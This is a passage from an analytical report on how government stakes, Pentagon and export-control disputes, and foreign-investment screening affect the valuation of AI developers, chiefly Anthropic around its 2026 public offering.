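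Private investors therefore gave up little because of Bpifrance's stake. They would have fewer possible buyers if they wanted to sell the whole company, but that would be true without Bpifrance. In return, Mistral has political support that an American competitor can't easily get in Europe. President Emmanuel Macron went on television to tell people to download its chatbot. This support might help Mistral sell to French ministries and banks, which want a supplier outside American control, more than it helps Mistral compete with Claude for American customers.

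The public bank bought Mistral shares alongside private investors, so it had no obvious way to get a better price than they did. This is the least worrying of the arrangements for investors, though Mistral was small enough in 2023 that a modest amount of public money could matter.

### Developers that don't need a rescue

State shareholders helped most when they supplied something the company lacked. GM needed cash when nobody else would provide enough, and MP needed a buyer that would keep buying if China cut its prices. Anthropic already has plenty of cash, so the gains that Inoue and colleagues found among Brazilian companies short of money probably don't apply to it. OpenAI is more like those companies because it is still making large losses, but the 5% stake it has discussed would be a gift, so OpenAI would receive no money for it.

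The studies give some idea of how much ordinary political influence might cost. If the 1.31-point gap found by Bortolotti and colleagues applied to Anthropic at its IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, a state investor would add about $20 billion less to the company's value than a comparable private one. Giving the government 5% of the company would cost its owners $75 billion. On these numbers, whether the government pays for its shares should matter more to investors than whether it interferes.

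That estimate could be much too low for a stake held by the US government. Many sovereign wealth funds, including the Gulf funds that have bought into American developers, invest in foreign companies that they can't tax, regulate or order to withdraw a product. The US government can do all of these things to OpenAI. It would be a shareholder with much more power to hurt the company and more ways to help it, so a study of foreign investors might miss most of the effect, good or bad.

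Intel's experience is also a limited guide to what foreign customers would do. A hospital in Munich can keep using servers with Intel processors even if relations with Washington get worse, but if it pays for Claude by the token, it needs Anthropic to answer each request. Events over 19 days in June gave it a reason to doubt that Anthropic always would. If a US government stake in Anthropic added to that doubt, the hospital could move most of its work to Mistral within weeks, whereas replacing its servers would take years.

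## How investors price state involvement

Most of Anthropic's value lies in profits it hasn't made yet, so investors have to guess how governments will treat it for decades. Investors pay less for a company if they think a government might harm it, and this reduction is called the political risk discount. Anthropic is so large that a small change in investors' guess can change its valuation by more than $100 billion. But its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion in the same months that the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and there is no good way to tell how much higher it would have risen without the dispute.

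### How political risk enters a valuation

If a company's cash flow grows at a steady rate, its value is next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. The required return is what investors could expect to earn on an equally risky investment. With a required return of 12% and growth of 6%, the difference is 6%, so the company is worth 16.7 times next year's cash flow.

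Now suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a government wipes out the company's value. To earn 12% on average, an investor needs about 14% in the years when nothing goes wrong. The divisor rises to 8%, and the company is worth 12.5 times its cash flow, a quarter less. (A year-by-year calculation gives about 12.1, but the shortcut is close enough for numbers this uncertain.)

The loss is large because the risk recurs every year. About three quarters of the value in this example comes from cash flows more than five years away, and the company has only a two-in-three chance of lasting 20 years.

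| Case | Multiple of next year's cash flow | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No political risk | 16.7 | |
| 2% yearly chance of losing everything | 12.5 | −25% |
| The same chance, but only for the next two years | 16.0 | −4% |
| 2% yearly chance of losing half | 14.3 | −14% |
| State support cuts the required return to 11% | 20.0 | +20% |
| The same support, with a 2% yearly chance of losing everything | 14.3 | −14% |

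State support can raise a valuation by the same arithmetic. A long government purchase commitment makes revenue steadier, and if investors therefore accept an 11% return instead of 12%, they would pay 20 times cash flow. But support that also exposes a company to politics can leave its owners worse off, as in the last row.

The third row matters for Anthropic because President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Investors who think this administration simply dislikes the company should take a few percent off its valuation. Those who expect every administration to want control of the best models should take off much more, even if both groups agree about how bad 2026 was.

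In *Anthropic*, a research note for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) also used a required return of 12% to value the AI company. Rolfes calculated that a valuation of $965 billion made sense if Anthropic produced $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 and grew by 3% a year afterward. Raising the required return to 14% would cut the valuation to roughly $735 billion.

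The June export order directly cost Anthropic perhaps $270 million in lost sales, about 0.03% of its valuation at the time. An order like that can greatly affect the price only by changing what investors expect next. In this model, a 0.67% yearly chance of total loss would reduce the company's value by 10%, or $150 billion at the valuation in its public offering. Two disputes are too few to show whether the yearly chance is 0.67% or zero.

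The 2% describes slow ruin through boycotts, bans and licenses better than it describes nationalization, for which the government would owe compensation.

Investors can also protect themselves by owning shares in several developers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would buy into the large AI companies as a group. If the government drives customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, an investor who owns shares in both loses much less than one who owns only Anthropic. Government action against the whole industry would hurt both investors.

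### What Anthropic warned about

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The company still warned in its S-1 that government attitudes toward it could affect its relationships with commercial customers and partners. The supply-chain risk designation had already shown how this could happen. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

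Anthropic's warnings about politics extend beyond the Pentagon. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement that spares a competitor in a similar position, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Anthropic also listed the possible return of export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for reviewing models before release, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

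Anthropic didn't name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September, but it told investors that it expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy. Investors therefore have to decide whether the company's opinions will permanently hurt its business. Those opinions could also help Anthropic win customers who care about safety, but that benefit is just as hard to measure.

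Nolan includes possible nationalization among the filing's political risks. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks Anthropic may have left out a cheaper version, in which the government takes only the two special shares that control the board. If a company had 100 million shares at $2 each, the government would pay $200 million to take all of them or $102 million to take 51%. Anthropic's two special shares, one belonging to the founders and the other to the trust, carry control but no claim on the company's value. A court would probably price them above zero, but the price might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then reported to be seeking.

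Ordinary shareholders would keep their stock but might get no compensation for losing a management they trusted. Porcaro suggests they would have a weak claim, partly because Anthropic had already warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. The government would probably still need an act of Congress, which Porcaro doesn't expect soon. A 0.5% annual chance of a seizure that halved the shares' value would lower the multiple in the example from 16.7 to 16, or by 4%. That would be about $60 billion at the valuation in the public offering, so omitting the risk matters even though a seizure is unlikely.

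### Why a risk factor isn't a forecast

Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

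Companies going public have a good reason to warn investors at length. US securities law requires a company to describe the material risks of buying its shares. If an S-1 contains a false statement about something important, or omits something it was required to include, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's buyers paid $93.5 billion, which is roughly the most they could claim, and an extra page of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies special protection for their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public depends even more on its warnings.

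Anthropic wrote that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract," criticism from influential politicians. It included "have attracted" because courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a problem as merely possible when it had already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Google's parent company over a security flaw it had found but not disclosed.

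The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus have no probabilities attached. Its lawyers would include a new export order whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%, so the warnings are very poor evidence of how likely each event is, and an investor can't add them up to calculate a discount. The State of AI, a newsletter, fairly points out that Anthropic can be sued over what it says in a prospectus, whereas talking about danger had been good marketing for the company for years. The list is therefore decent evidence of what management thinks could plausibly happen.

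Anthropic's own prediction of political harm was not a good guide to its valuation either. In March, its finance chief told a court that the company expected raising capital to cost more, but by the end of May it had raised $65 billion at more than twice its February valuation. The prediction may have been reasonable when it was made, because the court suspended most of the measures afterwards.

### What SpaceX and OpenAI have disclosed

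SpaceX, which owns xAI and is already publicly listed, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. It said it could lose existing work and new opportunities if those relationships deteriorated. This is an ordinary concern for a contractor with a large customer. Anthropic depends little on government sales and worries instead that officials will drive away its other customers.

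The difference affects how an investor would calculate the risk. A contractor's risk is roughly limited to the profit on its government sales. Anthropic's risk has no such limit, as became clear when Hegseth tried to make every military contractor boycott the company. SpaceX also faces some of this second kind of risk, because it needs launch licenses and radio spectrum as well as contracts.

OpenAI filed a confidential draft on June 8, according to Rolfes, but has since put off listing until 2027. A company doesn't have to publish such a draft until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so outsiders can't yet compare OpenAI's political warnings with Anthropic's. It would be useful to know how OpenAI describes the government's restriction of GPT-5.6, and whether it presents its proposed gift of 5% of its shares to the government as a risk or a protection.

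### Anthropic's price from February to December

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, a few weeks before the designation. In May, three months after the designation, it raised $65 billion at $965 billion. Both valuations include the money raised. Without the new $65 billion, the company was valued at $900 billion in May, so the February investors' shares were worth about 2.4 times what they had paid.

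| Date in 2026 | Price | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Multiple of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Private round, before the designation | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May | Private round, after the designation | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 18 | Public offering at $83 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| November 19 | First day's close, $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |
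| November 24 | Close of $81.91 | $1.48 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| December 4 | Close of $91.88 | $1.66 trillion | $68 billion | 24 |

The first two revenue figures are Rolfes's run rates, and the others are based on the third quarter's pace. The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026), so it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive. The last three valuations scale that figure by the share price.

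At February's multiple of 27 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.28 trillion in May, $310 billion more than investors valued it at. The multiple would have been expected to fall even without the Pentagon dispute, so the dispute may not account for the whole gap. Revenue had more than tripled in under four months, a pace no company can keep up, and investors in February were partly paying for growth that had already happened by May.

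February is also an imperfect baseline, because the dispute with the Pentagon had already begun. By May, a judge had suspended most of the resulting measures. Investors may well have seen some political risk in both months, and the two prices don't show whether they thought it had grown.

The difference in how Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners can account for Anthropic's lower revenue multiple. Rolfes put Anthropic at 20.5 times revenue in June and OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, at 26 to 34 times. OpenAI had avoided a fight with the Pentagon and was losing far more money, so the gap could suggest that investors valued Anthropic less because of its politics. But Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's multiple would be 28 to 39 if it left out its partners' share and its sales to Amazon and Google.

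The export order's effect on the price is even harder to measure, because Anthropic didn't sell new shares to private investors in the weeks after it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter. That quarter includes both the May funding round and the June order, so the increase probably reflects the round. Private sales between existing shareholders might have been a better test, but they tend to be small, and the price often includes fees or restrictions that buyers don't disclose. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that two revenue run-rate readings about two and a half months apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension either.

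Uncertainty about Anthropic's business is much larger than any plausible political discount. Rolfes's estimates of the company's fair value ran from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion, depending on its gross margin and its revenue in 2030, so a 10% discount for politics could go undetected.

### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and fell to about $97 within half an hour (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The next day, they fell more than 10% as investors sold AI stocks in general (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). On November 24, they dropped as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). On December 4, they rose 11% to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2%*, 2026).

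Commentators mostly didn't blame politics for the fall. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) attributed it to rising Treasury bond yields, the company's share classes and its lack of profit. If higher yields raise the required return from 12% to 12.5%, the multiple in the earlier example falls by 8%, from 16.7 to 15.4. That is twice the effect of a 2% chance in each of two years that the government destroys the company.

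Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) noted that investors widely treated the listing as a proxy for AI stocks. This makes it harder to tell how much of Anthropic's share price reflects politics, because the shares also move with news about Nvidia or interest rates.

A daily share price makes it possible for the first time to do an event study of Anthropic, like those on sovereign wealth funds, if the government issues another order against the company alone. A fall of 5% beyond that of other AI stocks would be worth about $80 billion, hundreds of times the estimated direct cost of the June order, and would mean that investors had changed their expectations for the future. The study would capture only the effect of surprise, though, so the price might barely move if everyone had already expected the order.

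The offering may also have changed the politics a little. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. At $83 a share, 20% of 980 million shares would be about $16 billion of stock held by voters. A president who harmed the company would now cost some of them money, though probably too few to matter much in an election.

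### How analysts described the risk

PitchBook's scorecard for AI companies has five parts, and none of them is political risk. Rolfes gave Anthropic these scores out of 10 on June 9, more than three months after the designation:

| Part | Weight | Anthropic's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 |
| Durability of its lead | 20% | 9.0 |
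| Independence in computing power | 15% | 8.0 |
| Overall | 100% | 8.2 |

The governance score concerned who would control Anthropic and how it would balance its mission with shareholders' returns. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion if SpaceX canceled its computing contract, but the note has no similar estimate for a government order. Three days after the note appeared, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best model off the market.

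An investor who took the dispute very seriously could still have preferred Anthropic, because adding political risk to PitchBook's scores might not have changed the ranking. If PitchBook had given political risk a weight of 15%, reduced the other weights proportionally, and scored Anthropic 3 out of 10 on it, Anthropic's total would have fallen to 7.4. OpenAI scored 4.8 overall, and even a perfect 10 on political risk would have raised its total only to 5.6.

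After the order, several commentators treated government action as a separate risk. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026) asked how to value a company whose best products the government can suddenly restrict. The investment site Oninvest cited Forbes, which called this a new type of regulatory risk, and AI Weekly, which warned that investors might value Anthropic lower if they saw repeated conflicts as structural. The second and third rows of the valuation table differ in whether the risk is structural, and show falls of 25% and 4% respectively.

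The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that the regulatory risk was obvious and that anyone betting on these companies should have expected it. He predicted that Anthropic and the administration would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The government kept Fable 5 restricted for another two weeks, and by early December it had not imposed a second export order on Anthropic. Even people who expected trouble had little idea when it would come or how long it would last.

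Some people blamed the company. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) repeated an unnamed Anthropic shareholder's complaint to the New York Post that Amodei had risked a lot by attacking a competitor in writing. One anonymous shareholder is weak evidence of what investors thought. But if the risk comes from a chief executive's behavior, public shareholders can do little about it, because they don't have the votes to replace anyone.

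Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly if the Pentagon dispute drew attention to that status again. They might worry that the directors would turn down profitable government work on principle. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* focused more on what would follow an accident, such as tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower releases. A developer's own mistakes can therefore create political risk even if officials are friendly at first.

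By November, professional investors who doubted the price had reasons other than politics. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, considered the valuation too high given the uncertainty about competition and the size of the market. These investors may have thought the price already reflected politics, or that politics mattered less than whether Anthropic would ever earn enough to pay for its computers.

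### Protection in the terms

Investors who worry about a government's involvement can ask for better terms instead of a lower price. Private investors in startups usually get preferred stock. If the company is sold or shut down, this stock often lets them take back their money before ordinary shareholders get anything.

Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for 0.1% of a developer, and a government ban then forced the developer to sell itself for $300 billion. The investor would get about $300 million with ordinary shares, but the full $1 billion with preferred stock, as long as the sale price covered everyone with the same right to repayment. So an investor could agree to a $965 billion valuation in May while expecting a fair amount of political trouble. This protection applies only in a sale or liquidation, so it wouldn't help if a ban only reduced the value of the shares for years.

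People who bought in the public offering got ordinary shares without this protection, so any worry about politics had to show up in the price. This makes the $83 offering price a somewhat better guide than the private valuations to how investors priced political risk. Anthropic set it above its planned range, so demand was strong enough to outweigh any political discount.

### Gulf money and foreign investment screening

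The US government also influences what developers pay for capital by deciding which foreigners may invest, and on what terms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions or ask the president to block a deal. Since a 2018 law, it can review even a small stake in a company that works on critical technology or holds sensitive personal data, if the investor gets any of these rights:

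- a seat on the board, or an observer's place at its meetings
- access to technical information that isn't public
- a say in important decisions about the technology or the data.

A fund that gives up all of these can usually avoid a review. In a February 2025 memorandum on investment policy, Trump said the United States would keep welcoming passive foreign investment of this kind. A Gulf state can therefore put billions of dollars into an American developer as long as it gets little more than a claim on the profits.

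Anthropic was slow to accept money from state funds. In March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, the company reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares, which carried no voting rights. In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a memo that later leaked that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He wanted purely financial investments, and admitted that investors could gain influence just by holding out the prospect of more money. Singapore's state fund GIC was one of the two main investors in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, and MGX, another Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead it.

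Giving up votes probably matters very little to these funds. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at only a slight discount to its one-vote shares, and Anthropic's founders would outvote everyone else anyway. The limits on information may matter more, since an investor who can't ask how the next model is doing has to rely on the same public figures as everyone else. But Anthropic now publishes its finances every quarter, so this disadvantage is smaller than it was.

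MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so if Washington punishes one developer and the others take its customers, the fund recovers part of its loss. The fund may also care about more than returns, because the United Arab Emirates needs export licenses from Washington to buy the American chips it wants, and a large investment in American AI might help it get them. An investor with that motive might accept a lower return than a pension fund would, which would make capital cheaper for the developer. That support would come from a foreign state and depend on its relations with the United States.

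Screening can be expensive for a company that needs money to pay for computers, because it can delay a stock market listing. The chipmaker Cerebras filed to go public in September 2024, when G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, was both its largest customer and an investor. The committee's review of G42's stake helped hold up the listing. Cerebras announced clearance six months later, at the end of March 2025, after G42 had agreed to take non-voting shares.

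Anthropic is now less exposed to this problem, because its public offering raised more than any of its private rounds, and foreign funds can buy its shares on Nasdaq without asking for special rights. OpenAI still relies on private investors. If the government barred Gulf funds from its next round, OpenAI would have to raise the money elsewhere, probably at a lower valuation, and its existing owners would bear the cost.
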